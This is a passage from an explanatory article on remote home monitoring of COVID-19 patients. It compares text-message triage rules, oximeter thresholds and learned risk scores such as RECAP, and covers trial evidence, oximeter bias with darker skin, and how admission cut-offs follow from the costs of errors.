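2. Patients who replied "worse" got a second text, asking whether it was harder than usual to breathe.
3. A "yes" sent an alert to a team of clinicians, on duty day and night, who had to contact the patient within an hour.

Patients could also text "worse" at any other time and hear from a clinician within the hour.

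*Remote Monitoring of Patients with Covid-19* (Morgan, Balachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes a further set of rules for the call. A nurse sent patients to an emergency department if, for example, they could not complete a sentence. Patients who were breathing harder or faster than usual got a remote appointment with a doctor or other senior clinician within 2 to 12 hours, and the rest got advice.

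The first question compared the patient with 12 hours earlier, so someone who declined slowly could truthfully answer "same" every time and never reach the question about breathing. A patient with silent hypoxia might also feel no worse. Some patients wanted to report symptoms other than breathlessness, and one asked Chaiyachati and colleagues' interviewers how much worse a person should feel before going to the emergency room.

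Morgan and colleagues' figures for the first 3,000 people invited suggest how much the questions missed. Of the patients who went to an emergency department within 12 hours of an alert, 90 had a traceable record, and hospitals admitted 38 of them. Another 107 went without an alert, on their own initiative or on another clinician's advice, and hospitals admitted about 40% of them. Slightly fewer than half of these admissions therefore followed a recent alert. The team also counted the other admissions as successes, because COVID Watch was not meant to be the only way to reach hospital. They could not count patients who died at home without an alert, because reports of deaths outside hospital arrived too late.

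### Two oximeter rules

Some COVID Watch patients also received a pulse oximeter and texted in their readings. Staff called them if their oxygen saturation was below 90%, or if it was below 95% and had fallen by more than 3%. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah, patients took each reading after walking in place for a minute, and the fall was measured from their first reading.

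NHS England introduced COVID Oximetry @home in November 2020 for people with symptoms who were 65 or over or at higher risk from COVID-19. *Population-level impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) reports two fixed cut-offs: patients with an oxygen saturation reading of 93% or 94% were to contact primary care, and those with 92% or less were to call the emergency services. Patients usually took readings three times a day for 14 days, according to *Acute remote home monitoring of acutely ill patients with COVID-19*. Some local services collected the readings by app and others by telephone, and how often staff rang patients also varied.

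The table below shows how the two rules would treat a hypothetical patient whose saturation starts at 95% and slowly falls. The fall is in percentage points, and both services are assumed to get the same readings.

| Day of monitoring | Reading | Fall from first reading | Penn's rule | England's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | No call | No action |
| 3 | 94% | 1 | No call | Contact primary care |
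| 5 | 93% | 2 | No call | Contact primary care |
| 6 | 92% | 3 | No call | Call emergency services |
| 7 | 91% | 4 | Staff ring the patient | Call emergency services |
| 8 | 89% | 6 | Staff ring the patient | Call emergency services |

Under England's rule, this patient should seek help on day 3 and call the emergency services on day 6. Under Penn's, staff ring the patient on day 7. The gap depends on the first reading. If it had been 98%, the 94% reading on day 3 would have been a four-point fall, and both rules would have triggered action that day.

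Penn's rule therefore works best for people who join while their lungs are still healthy. A patient whose first reading was already 91% would get no call until it dropped to 89%, whereas England's rule would send them for emergency care at once. But a person with chronic lung disease may live with a saturation of 91% or 92%, which England's fixed cut-off would class as an emergency every day. Under Penn's rule, they would get a call only if their reading dropped.

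Penn's scheme was more cautious than the example suggests. Its patients kept answering the questions about breathing, which could trigger an alert sooner, and walking for a minute can reveal low oxygen that a reading at rest would miss. Penn's staff also called the patient, while under the English advice patients had to notice a low reading and call for help themselves.

### How many alerts can a service answer?

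COVID Watch could monitor many patients with few nurses because most patients never needed a call. At its peak, the equivalent of seven full-time nurses looked after 1,000 patients around the clock. The Penn Medicine Nudge Unit's *COVID Watch* reports that texts alone were enough for 83% of the more than 18,500 people who enrolled in the first year, and that the median response time to an alert was 14 minutes.

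At Penn, Morgan and colleagues widened the trigger from breathlessness to include fever, fatigue, nausea or vomiting, and chest pain. Calls rose almost tenfold, but nurses sent no more patients to an emergency department than before, and the team went back to the old rule after a day. The result clearly shows that the broader rule increased calls, but it is weaker evidence that the extra symptoms were useless. Nurses had been making only about two emergency referrals a day, and one day is too short to detect a modest increase.

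The experience of Nîmes, in southern France, suggests that milder symptoms can matter. *Use of short message service in at-home COVID-19 patient management* (Loubet, Czeschan and colleagues, 2020) describes how patients there answered four questions by text each morning: whether they had got worse, whether they had trouble breathing, whether they could wash, dress and eat without difficulty, and whether they could carry on isolating. A patient with any severe answer became "red" and got an immediate call from a doctor. Those with only moderate problems became "orange", and a doctor rang within two hours to check that they had followed advice to see their GP.

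Ten patients were admitted to the hospital's infectious diseases department because they had got worse, and nine of them were classed as orange. If doctors had called only red patients, they would have called just one of the ten. But the orange category also created a lot of work. Loubet and colleagues write that 688 of the 1,007 patients became orange or red at some point, but their table gives 688 as the number who stayed green, which would mean only 319 were flagged. Doctors therefore had about 69 or 32 flagged patients for every admission, depending on which figure is right.

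Confirming low readings before referring patients is another way to reduce alerts. *Impact of self-administered pulse oximetry among non-hospitalized patients* (Roberts, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports a Honduran trial in which 897 people received oximeters. Of these, 315 (35%) had at least one reading of 94% or less, but nurses made referrals for low oxygen only for the 47 (5%) whose reading was still that low during the daily call. Too few people in the trial became severely ill to show whether ignoring the brief dips was safe.

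A few services measured much more. In *Remote monitoring of COVID-19 positive high-risk patients in domestic isolation*, an in-ear sensor recorded oxygen saturation, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature every 15 minutes, and staff combined these in a modified version of the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. The team sent 20 of 153 patients to hospital, and seven of the 20 needed intensive care, which is a high proportion. But someone had to watch the data day and night, and the typical patient wore the sensor for only about 13 hours a day.

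### When a patient stops replying

A missed reply to a text is hard to interpret. Chaiyachati and colleagues found that the people most annoyed by the texts were those with few or no symptoms and those too ill to reply promptly. A patient who doesn't reply could therefore have recovered and lost interest, or could urgently need a call.

COVID Watch sent one reminder to people who did not answer its invitation and dropped them after 48 hours. Someone too ill to reply on day 5 could therefore be out of the scheme by day 7, just before the most dangerous period. According to NEJM Journal Watch, almost 87% of the 3,488 people enrolled by the end of November 2020 answered at least one text, while roughly 450 never answered any. Morgan and colleagues traced 58 emergency visits by patients who declined or left early, and 52% of these visits ended in admission, compared with 42% of visits after an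 alert. The numbers are small, but they don't support assuming that people who stop replying are well.

Other schemes followed up more persistently when people did not reply. In the south of Ireland, *Measuring the effectiveness of an automated text messaging active surveillance system* describes daily texts to people who had been exposed to the virus but had no symptoms. Those who did not answer got a second text after four hours, and if they ignored that too, a clinician or nurse contacted them. These healthy contacts were followed up more firmly than the patients Penn had invited. The CDC's text system, described in *An Evaluation of the Text Illness Monitoring (TIM) Platform for COVID-19*, sent people who did not reply a reminder and then automatically alerted staff. In Honduras, nurses phoned every patient daily and tried a second contact person if the patient did not answer. They completed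 97.7% of their calls, but this took more than 12,000 conversations for 1,821 people.

An automated service could not follow up every missed text in this way. In Penn's oximeter trial, even patients who sent in at least one reading answered 69% of the requests. At that rate, 1,000 patients with two requests a day would leave about 600 unanswered daily, far too many for seven nurses who also had to handle alerts. A more practical rule would be to call after two missed check-ins in a row, or after one if the patient's last answer was "worse" or the last reading was low.

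Patients may also reply but not act on the advice. In a Dutch pilot trial (Smit, Venekamp and colleagues, 2023, *Home monitoring by pulse oximetry of primary care patients with COVID-19*), researchers told 21 people to repeat any reading below 94% after five minutes' rest, and to contact their GP if it was still low. The patients took almost all the requested measurements. Ten had a low reading, but only six contacted the GP. In Honduras, nurses told 100 people to come in for an examination, and at most 28 did so. Many others first said they had gone, or left it unclear, but admitted they had not when staff checked. These results favour requiring staff to ring the patient over leaving the next step to the patient.

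The length of monitoring matters too. The Honduran nurses normally stopped calling ten days after the first symptoms, which would have been too soon for many of the Guangdong patients who got worse.

### Does an oximeter beat a question about breathlessness?

Silent hypoxia is the reason to expect that it would. In a randomised trial between 29 November 2020 and 5 February 2021, Penn Medicine tested whether detecting silent hypoxia leads to better outcomes.

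Everyone in the trial received the COVID Watch texts, and half also got an oximeter. The main analysis covered the 1,217 people who tested positive. Over 30 days, those with an oximeter averaged 29.4 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 29.5 days for those without (difference −0.1 days, 95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.2).

| Within 30 days | Texts and oximeter (611 people) | Texts only (606 people) |
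|---|---|---|
| Days alive and out of hospital | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Emergency department visit | 57 (9.3%) | 68 (11.2%) |
| Hospital admission | 43 (7.0%) | 41 (6.8%) |
| Death | 5 (0.8%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Telephone contacts per person | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The clearest difference was that the oximeter group had 0.9 more telephone contacts per person, which would be about 900 extra calls per 1,000 patients. Patients with an oximeter were no less worried about their symptoms after one or two weeks.

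The main outcome left little room for improvement, because about 93% of patients never went into hospital and so scored close to 30 days. If oximeters had prevented all three deaths in the texts-only group, the average for 606 people would have risen by no more than 0.15 days, because each death removes at most 30 days from the total. That increase lies within the confidence interval. The trial makes a large benefit for typical patients unlikely, but it could not have detected a small reduction in deaths.

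Smit and colleagues object that most of the patients in the trial had mild symptoms. Penn also already offered oximeters to higher-risk people leaving its emergency departments, so the trial may have included few of the patients most likely to benefit. Because the researchers considered it unethical to leave anyone unmonitored, they compared questions alone with questions plus an oximeter, and no group used an oximeter in place of the questions.

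In the Honduran trial, published in November 2025, Roberts and colleagues studied 1,821 people at higher risk between March 2022 and January 2023. All had tested positive and were either at least 60, or aged 45 to 59 with a condition such as diabetes or obesity. They were assigned to daily calls alone or daily calls plus an oximeter, according to the day they joined. The nurses asked about chest pain, difficulty breathing, rapid breathing, new confusion, and blue or grey lips or nails. Anyone with a warning sign was referred for an examination.

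Nurses referred 62 of the 897 people with an oximeter (6.9%) and 38 of the 924 without one (4.2%). Low readings account for the whole difference. Nine people in the oximeter group and six in the other group were admitted to hospital. The odds ratio was 1.55, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 4.37, so oximeters could have greatly reduced or greatly increased admissions. One person in the group without oximeters died.

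Using figures from the Delta wave of 2021, Roberts and colleagues expected 7.5% of the group without oximeters to die, or about 69 people. By the time their study began, 90% of the participants had received at least three vaccine doses, many had already had COVID-19, and the milder Omicron variant had replaced Delta, so there were hardly any deaths that an oximeter could prevent.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and for rare outcomes it depends more on the number of events than on the number of participants. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups, the number needed in each group for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

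7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

By this calculation, the trial needed about 800 people per group to detect the drop in deaths it was designed for, from 7.5% to 4.2%. A trial would need about 7,200 per group to detect a halving of the 0.65% admission rate among people without oximeters, and more than 43,000 per group to detect a halving of a death rate of one in 924. The Honduran result is therefore weak evidence of what an oximeter would have done for an unvaccinated 70-year-old in 2020.

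Roberts and colleagues found that mildly low oxygen was common and usually harmless in a vaccinated population. Of the 315 people with a low reading, 187 had neither a raised breathing rate when they joined nor rapid breathing during the calls. The researchers class these as silent hypoxia, though nearly all the low readings were between 90% and 93%, far above the levels in the Sri Lankan cases. Rapid breathing was a stronger warning sign. People who reported it on a call had 32 times the odds of hospital admission, although with only 15 admissions the confidence interval runs from 4 to 232. This fits Dhont and colleagues' argument, and a service can ask about rapid breathing without sending anyone a device.

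The Dutch pilot was the only one of the three trials to select people with more serious symptoms. Five of the 21 patients given oximeters went into hospital, compared with one of the 20 in the comparison group. The oximeters may have detected low oxygen that needed treatment, or the difference may be chance (p = 0.18). Eight people in the comparison group had used their own oximeters, which would have made any real effect harder to see.

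For people at low risk, the evidence favours symptom questions over an oximeter, because the questions produced similar outcomes with fewer calls. The trials don't settle which is better for older, unvaccinated people with worsening symptoms. An oximeter is still a reasonable precaution for them, because the questions can miss low oxygen in people who don't feel breathless, and the drawback is mostly extra calls.

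### Skin tone and a fixed cut-off

An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each gets through, since haemoglobin absorbs them differently when it carries oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and on average oximeters read too high in people with darker skin. A patient whose oxygen is dangerously low can therefore get a reassuring reading. Roberts and colleagues correctly describe this error as too high when discussing their trial's limits, but wrongly describe it as too low in their introduction.

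The best evidence on the pulse oximeters that English patients used at home comes from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* by Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026). They tested 903 intensive care patients with five models that the NHS had supplied for COVID Oximetry @home, and compared 11,018 readings with the oxygen in arterial blood taken at the same moment. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, a handheld device that records skin colour, instead of relying on ethnicity or a colour chart.

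At the same true saturation, the oximeters read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher in a typical patient with dark skin than in one with light skin, depending on the model. With a fixed cut-off, this small difference can lead to different advice. If an oximeter shows 94% for a light-skinned patient and 95% for a dark-skinned patient with the same blood oxygen, only the first meets England's threshold for seeking help.

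Under the English guidance, a saturation of 92% or less called for emergency care, and one above 94% called for no action. Martin and colleagues counted how often oximeters showed more than 94% when the patient's true saturation was 92% or less. Across the five oximeter models, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin. False alarms were less common with darker skin because the oximeters overestimated saturation more often.

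The choice of oximeter also mattered. The worst model missed low oxygen more often in light-skinned patients (26.9%) than the best model did in dark-skinned patients (7.6%). A health service could therefore have prevented many misses by buying a better oximeter.

No single higher cut-off works for people with darker skin, because the size of the error differs between oximeter models and changes with the true saturation. Martin and colleagues advise giving more weight to trends than to single readings, especially in patients with darker skin. That favours a rule like Penn's, because an error that stays the same cancels out when a patient's reading is compared with an earlier one. The protection is only partial, because all five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, which makes a real fall look smaller than it is.

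These figures may not carry over exactly to people at home. Intensive care patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the skin-tone error worse, and only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or less. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review of earlier studies, found that nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. But only one of the 400 participants in the largest of those nine had dark skin, so that study could hardly have found a difference. In Penn's trial, oximeters made no more difference to days alive and out of hospital for Black patients than for white patients, but that outcome was not sensitive enough to reveal missed cases of low oxygen.

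### What regulators asked for in 2025 and 2026

The international standard for oximeters requires tests on only ten people and sets no requirement for skin tone. Its measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, which combines the average error (bias) with the random scatter and is calculated as √(bias² + scatter²). Scatter usually contributes more to this figure than bias does. An oximeter with a scatter of 2.5 points and no bias has an error of 2.5 points, while one with the same scatter and a bias of 1.5 points has an error of 2.9. Both are within a limit of 3 points, though the second would miss far more patients near a cut-off. In Britain, manufacturers do not have to meet this standard, according to Martin and colleagues. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, expects them to comply but does not approve devices itself.

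The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed stricter tests in January 2025. Under its draft guidance, manufacturers would test each oximeter on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones and report how the bias varies with skin tone. Devices that perform comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement of this on the label. The guidance was still a non-binding draft in 2026. It would also allow a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin at the saturations that matter for home monitoring. That is about the largest difference Martin and colleagues found, and they suggest regulators may need a stricter limit.

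Voluntary guidance has had a modest effect before. In 2013 the FDA recommended that pulse oximeter manufacturers include people with a range of skin tones in their tests. According to Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters*, a study of the agency's published clearance summaries found that only 25% of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary.

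The FDA's new draft guidance does not cover oximeters sold for sport, aviation or general wellness, which the agency does not review before sale, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. A patient who buys an oximeter in a shop may well have one of these, and a monitoring service that accepts readings from patients' own devices cannot know how far to trust those readings.

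## Could a learned risk score choose better than fixed rules?

Under England's oximeter rule, a reading of 94% led to the same advice for a patient of 45 and one of 85. A learned risk score can weigh the reading along with age and symptoms, so in principle it should choose better, but there is little evidence that it does for patients at home. Most COVID-19 scores were developed using data from hospital patients and needed blood tests or scans. RECAP, a score designed for remote use, separated patients by risk about as well as the NHS 111 scripts had. A chest patch detected more deteriorating patients than an oximeter did, but that result is based on 22 people who were admitted to hospital.

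### From past patients to a probability

Each past patient's record contains an outcome and a set of inputs, which are facts known when someone had to make a decision. A computer finds the input weights that make the predicted risks best fit the outcomes.

RECAP (Remote Covid Assessment in Primary Care) is a simple example. Its telephone version, RECAP-GP, learned from 1,863 patients with suspected COVID-19 at UK GP practices between October 2020 and February 2021. The outcome was at least one night in hospital with COVID-19 within 28 days of the first symptoms. The score adds up these weights:

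| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.32 |
| Each year of age | 0.04 |
| Male | 0.56 |
| High blood pressure | 0.56 |
| Feeling feverish | 0.75 |
| Shivering fits | 0.10 |
| Breathless on moderate exertion | 0.22 |
| Breathless on mild exertion | 0.61 |
| Too breathless at rest to finish a sentence | 1.69 |

If the total is *x*, the predicted risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*). For a feverish man of 72 who is not breathless and has normal blood pressure, *x* is −6.32 + 2.88 + 0.56 + 0.75 = −2.13, which gives a risk of about 11%. For a man of 25 with the same symptoms, the risk is about 2%. RECAP uses two cut-offs. Patients below 2.7% are "green" and get reassurance and advice on what to do if they get worse, those between 2.7% and 9.8% are "amber" and need monitoring, and those above 9.8% are "red" and may need hospital. The 72-year-old is therefore red and the 25-year-old is green.

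Singapore's fixed rules, unlike the British ones, also referred older patients, so a service can get much of this benefit by asking about age. A learned score also estimates how much each fact matters, and it can add up several modest risks that would not trigger any single rule.

Those estimates need a lot of data. Only about 80 of the 1,863 patients went into hospital, too few to distinguish the effect of diabetes from chance, so RECAP-GP leaves diabetes out. The much larger Yorkshire study found that diabetes clearly raised the risk. RECAP-GP also doesn't include how long the patient has been ill, which Singapore's rules did.

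Public Health Scotland warned that RECAP's weights might confuse users. It gave the example of a feverish 45-year-old man with high blood pressure, who would be amber with "moderate" breathlessness (8.1% risk) but red with "mild" breathlessness (11.5%). The agency misread the scale. "Mild" means breathless on mild exertion, which is worse than being breathless only on moderate exertion. But shivering fits do, oddly, add less to the risk than merely feeling feverish, probably because too few patients had shivering fits for a reliable estimate.

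### Five severe cases in Wenzhou

One of the earliest learned models came from New York University and two hospitals in Wenzhou, China. Jiang, Coffee and colleagues reported 70% to 80% accuracy in predicting which patients would develop acute respiratory distress syndrome in *Towards an Artificial Intelligence Framework for Data-Driven Prediction of Coronavirus Clinical Severity* (2020). One of the researchers hoped the finished tool would help doctors judge "who can safely go home", according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News.

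The model learned from 53 hospital patients. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that five developed the syndrome and none died. A rule that predicted "no severe illness" for everyone would have been right for 48 of the 53, or 91%. A model could reach about 80% accuracy by classifying 42 of the 48 milder patients correctly and missing all five severe ones.

Researchers sometimes measure accuracy on equal numbers of severe and mild cases, where guessing would score 50%. An accuracy of 80% would then be better than chance, but the estimate would still depend on five severe patients. If the model had identified four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 28% to 99%.

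The most predictive features were a slightly raised liver enzyme, body aches and high haemoglobin, two of which require a blood test. All five severe patients were men, and men tend to have more haemoglobin than women, so the model may partly have been detecting sex. Age was a weaker predictor, although the Chinese case count had shown a steep rise in deaths among older people. The patients' average age was 43 and few were old, as NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, acknowledged. With hardly any patients around 80, the model couldn't learn the risk at that age.

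In the World Economic Forum's *This AI model has predicted which patients will get the sickest* (2020), two of the researchers called the tool a proof of concept and said it needed much more data before anyone used it.

### Learning from the wrong patients

A larger sample solves only part of the problem. *Early prediction of level-of-care requirements in patients with COVID-19* (Hao, Sotudian and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 2,566 people who tested positive in March and April 2020 at five hospitals in the Boston network that ran the hotline and chatbot. Of these, 930 went into hospital, 273 needed intensive care and 217 needed a ventilator.

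Their best model for predicting hospital admission had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was admitted gets a higher score than one who was not, so guessing gives 0.5. The abstract calls this figure "accuracy", which could make readers think the model was right about 88% of patients. A simpler version with 11 inputs had an AUC of 0.83, and 0.84 at a hospital whose records the researchers left out of the training data.

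The admission model used oxygen saturation, breathing rate, pulse, temperature and blood pressure, all recorded when the patient came to a clinic or emergency department. It did not need blood tests or scans, but the models for intensive care and ventilation used both blood results and chest images. At the hospital kept out of training, the intensive care model's correct predictions came a median of 17 hours before the patient entered intensive care. That is too little notice for a caller on day 3 of the illness, who needs a forecast for the following week.

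Sicker patients were also harder to tell apart. When Hao and colleagues limited the intensive care model to 628 patients with fuller blood results, the best AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.83, and to 0.77 at the separate hospital. A prediction based on CURB-65, an older pneumonia score that doctors can add up by hand, also reached 0.77 there. This shows that a learned model can lose much of its advantage in a new hospital. It doesn't prove that the older score was as good, because the CURB-65 prediction did far worse in the other tests.

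A service that sends people home below a fixed level of risk needs a model with good discrimination and good calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and the AUC measures it. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. Even a model that ranks patients perfectly can predict risks that are too high or too low.

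Suppose a health service took a model trained on the Boston patients, 36% of whom went into hospital, and used it on GP patients in north-west London, where 3.7% did. The odds of admission were about 15 times as high in Boston. If each symptom were equally informative in both places, a London patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of only about 1.7%. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so its AUC would be unchanged. The service could correct the error by lowering the model's starting value by about 2.7, the natural logarithm of 15, but it would first need to know what share of its own patients went into hospital.

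Missing inputs rule out many models. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* set out to test 144 models on hospital patients in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers dropped 94 because inputs such as scans or blood results were unavailable, and only four models reached the final test. Patients at home usually have even fewer measurements available than those hospital patients did.

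More recent work still relies heavily on hospital data. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Lung Immune Responses to Viral Infections*, a review, describes a model that predicted which of 11,409 intensive care patients with sepsis would develop acute respiratory distress syndrome. The model was 77.5% accurate, but 66.9% of the patients developed the syndrome, so predicting it for everyone would have been about 67% accurate.

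### What the BMJ review found

The most thorough check of the COVID-19 models is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a review updated for two years. It assessed each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in the study's design or analysis made its model look better than it was. The first update examined 66 models from studies found by 7 April 2020 and recommended none of them for use.

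The final version covers studies up to February 2021. Of 606 prognostic models and tests of existing models, 545 (90%) had a high risk of bias and 29 (5%) had a low risk. The sample was too small in 67%. Half of the new models were trained on 414 patients or fewer, and the median number who had the outcome was 74. Only about a quarter of the studies plotted calibration. Researchers did not publish the full equation for 79% of the new models, which makes those models hard for others to test or correct.

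A high risk of bias makes a model's reported performance unreliable, but it does not prove that the model is bad. Among the few studies at low risk of bias, AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for new models and from 0.56 to 0.78 for existing models tested on new patients. All the tests of existing models used one British hospital dataset of 411 people, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere.

Seven new models had a low risk of bias, but none was designed for deciding whether a caller with symptoms could stay at home. Four, the QCovid models, estimated risk in the general population from age, ethnicity, deprivation, weight and existing illnesses, but did not account for how ill a person was that day. One was for emergency departments and two were for patients already in hospital. Wynants and colleagues concluded that few models suited people who went to primary care with symptoms.

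### RECAP on new patients

RECAP came out after the review's search ended. Its designers tested RECAP-GP on patients of GP practices in north-west London and on people referred from 111 to the Covid-19 Clinical Assessment Service. A second score, RECAP-O2, combined age, breathlessness and fatigue with oxygen saturation. The designers trained it on data from 1,948 people in south-east London who had oximeters and answered questions on WhatsApp, and tested it on later users of the same service.

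The table shows how many people in each group went into hospital:

| | RECAP-GP, London practices | RECAP-GP, Clinical Assessment Service | RECAP-O2, later users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 18 of 1,453 (1.2%) | 25 of 1,512 (1.7%) | 7 of 1,183 (0.6%) |
| Amber | 50 of 797 (6.3%) | 45 of 958 (4.7%) | 9 of 457 (2.0%) |
| Red | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 12 of 204 (5.9%) | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| Sensitivity, counting amber and red as positive | 80% | 70% | 63% |
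| Specificity | 62% | 57% | 71% |

RECAP-GP had an AUC of 0.80 and RECAP-O2 had an AUC of 0.84 on the data used to develop them. The designers set the lower cut-off to catch 90% of admissions, but it caught a smaller share in all three tests. RECAP-O2 had a negative predictive value of 99.4%, but marking everyone green would have given 98.9%.

NHS 111 triage in Yorkshire had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 62%, close to RECAP-GP's results. The comparison is rough because the Yorkshire researchers counted deaths and organ support instead of hospital stays, and studied an earlier wave. Still, it doesn't suggest that learned weights improve triage much. A fair test would apply both methods to the same callers and count the same outcomes.

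Public Health Scotland also objected that RECAP's designers had shown calibration only for the patients used to develop the scores. The counts in the table allow a partial check. Everyone in RECAP-GP's red group had a predicted risk of at least 9.8%, but only 5.9% of the red callers to the Clinical Assessment Service went into hospital, so the predictions were too high for them. The red group in that service was also at barely higher risk than the amber group, so the upper cut-off was little help in deciding whom to send to hospital.

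RECAP-GP does not include an oxygen reading because only about 15% of the records from GP practices and the Clinical Assessment Service contained one. When a reading is available, RECAP-O2 uses it more flexibly than a fixed cut-off. A fall from 97% to 93% multiplies the odds of admission by about 3.7, and the predicted risk also depends on the patient's age and symptoms. But RECAP-O2 implausibly gives slightly lower scores to patients who get breathless walking around a room than to those with no breathlessness, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

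Calibration in primary care can be better than this. *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for hospital admission* tested a model on 830 primary care patients in the second wave. The model had an AUC of 0.79, and its predicted risks were close to the observed ones. About 15% of these patients were admitted to hospital, four times the share in RECAP's London practices, so even a score from primary care may need recalibrating before another service uses it.

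### A chest patch at home

A wearable sensor can supply measurements that a telephone call can't. *Wearable sensor derived decompensation index for continuous remote monitoring* (Richards, Tweardy and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 400 people with COVID-19 in Chicago, 40 of whom had just left hospital. Participants wore a chest patch that recorded heart signals, movement and skin temperature for up to 28 days. Every hour, software turned the previous day's data into 361 features, such as breathing rate during sleep, and a model based on decision trees estimated the risk of hospital admission.

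The analysis compared 22 people who went into hospital with 308 who did not get worse, and the model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. In the two days before admission, the model raised an alert for 19 of the 22, while simulated alerts based on oximeter and temperature readings caught 10. Part of the advantage came from the patch, which required no effort from the patient. Four of the 22 took no oxygen reading in those two days, and the model flagged all four.

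The researchers set the alert threshold so that people who stayed out of hospital were falsely on alert for 7% of hours. At that rate, about 70 of every 1,000 such patients would be on alert at any moment. A service would need a rule for which alerts to answer, such as calling patients only when an alert lasts several hours.

With 361 features and only 22 admissions, a model can easily pick up patterns that exist by chance. Richards and colleagues guarded against this by repeatedly training the model on some participants and testing it on others, but they had too few admissions to set aside a separate test group. They also ran the model on 161 people without COVID-19 and got a similar false alarm rate, 7.4%, but this test couldn't measure how many sick patients the model would catch elsewhere. Several of the researchers worked for physIQ, which made the monitoring platform.

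The sensor data also influenced the outcome. Clinicians watched the patch data during the study and urged people to seek care if they seemed to be getting worse. Of the 25 participants who were hospitalized, 14 had gone to the emergency department because the team urged them to. The model may therefore have learned partly what worried the team. The comparison with the oximeter was also retrospective, so it can't show whether acting on the model's alerts would have improved anyone's care.

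An earlier wearable study shows how hard it is to find enough patients who get worse. *Observational study on wearable biosensors and machine learning-based remote monitoring* (Un, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports on 34 people with mild COVID-19 recruited from a Hong Kong hospital. Their median age was 32, and their average early warning score was below 1, so nearly all their vital signs were normal.

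### How a score goes out of date

Each weight in a risk score reflects how a fact about patients was related to an outcome when the data were collected. In the London WhatsApp service, hospital admissions fell from 3.3% in the group used to train RECAP-O2 to 0.9% in the group used to test it, probably because more people had been vaccinated. If vaccination had cut everyone's odds by the same proportion, the score would have ranked patients in the same order, and lowering its starting value would have corrected the predicted risks. Wynants and colleagues expect changes in variants and immunity to affect mainly calibration.

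Vaccination can also make the score rank patients less accurately, because Britain vaccinated its oldest people first. RECAP-GP gives a 75-year-old more than three times the odds of an otherwise identical 45-year-old. In spring 2021 the older person was much more likely to be vaccinated, so the true difference in odds was probably smaller. This may be one reason the red and amber groups at the Clinical Assessment Service, which enrolled patients from March to May 2021, had such similar risks.

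Some researchers built new models after Omicron arrived. *Predicting clinical outcomes of SARS-CoV-2 infection during the Omicron wave* used vaccination status and other data from the records of 172,814 US veterans who tested positive in 2022 to predict hospital admission, with an AUC of 0.82. *Risk Stratification Model for Severe COVID-19 Disease* presents an Israeli model designed for Omicron because earlier models were based on more dangerous variants. Its developers warn that it also needs testing before it is applied to another variant.

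Changes in admission habits are harder to correct. RECAP and the Chicago model both predict hospital admission, which depends on doctors' decisions as well as on illness. If hospitals filled up and doctors admitted only half as many equally sick patients, a score updated with those records would roughly halve its risk estimates, although the patients would be no safer. Deaths and organ support are less affected by this problem, but among the Yorkshire callers they were only about a quarter as common as admissions, so a score that predicted them would need data from far more patients.

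Fixed rules also go out of date, but clinicians can rewrite a question as soon as they see it is wrong. A service updating a score like RECAP must wait 28 days for outcomes and then obtain linked records. In Yorkshire, getting those records took too long to help in the later waves.

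## How should the cut-off change when hospitals fill up?

A risk score such as RECAP estimates how likely a patient is to become seriously ill, but somebody has to choose the risk above which a patient should go into hospital. That cut-off should rise when beds run short, because admitting someone who would have recovered at home may then keep out a sicker person. How far it should rise depends on how much harm is done by admitting patients who don't need a bed and by leaving at home patients who do. In England, national investigators found no written decision to accept more risk for people who rang 111. The London Ambulance Service wrote down a higher cut-off in March 2020 and lowered it about four weeks later.

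### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of becoming seriously ill. Let *C*₁ be the harm of admitting someone who would have recovered at home, and *C*₂ the harm of leaving a serious case at home. *C*₂ should include only the harm that admission would have prevented, since some patients die even if admitted.

If the patient goes into hospital, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. If the patient stays at home, it is *pC*₂. Admission is therefore the better choice when *pC*₂ > (1 − *p*)*C*₁, which rearranges to

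*p* > *C*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If a missed serious case is 49 times as bad as a needless admission, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If a bed shortage triples the harm of a needless admission, the cut-off rises to 3 ÷ 52, or about 5.8%.

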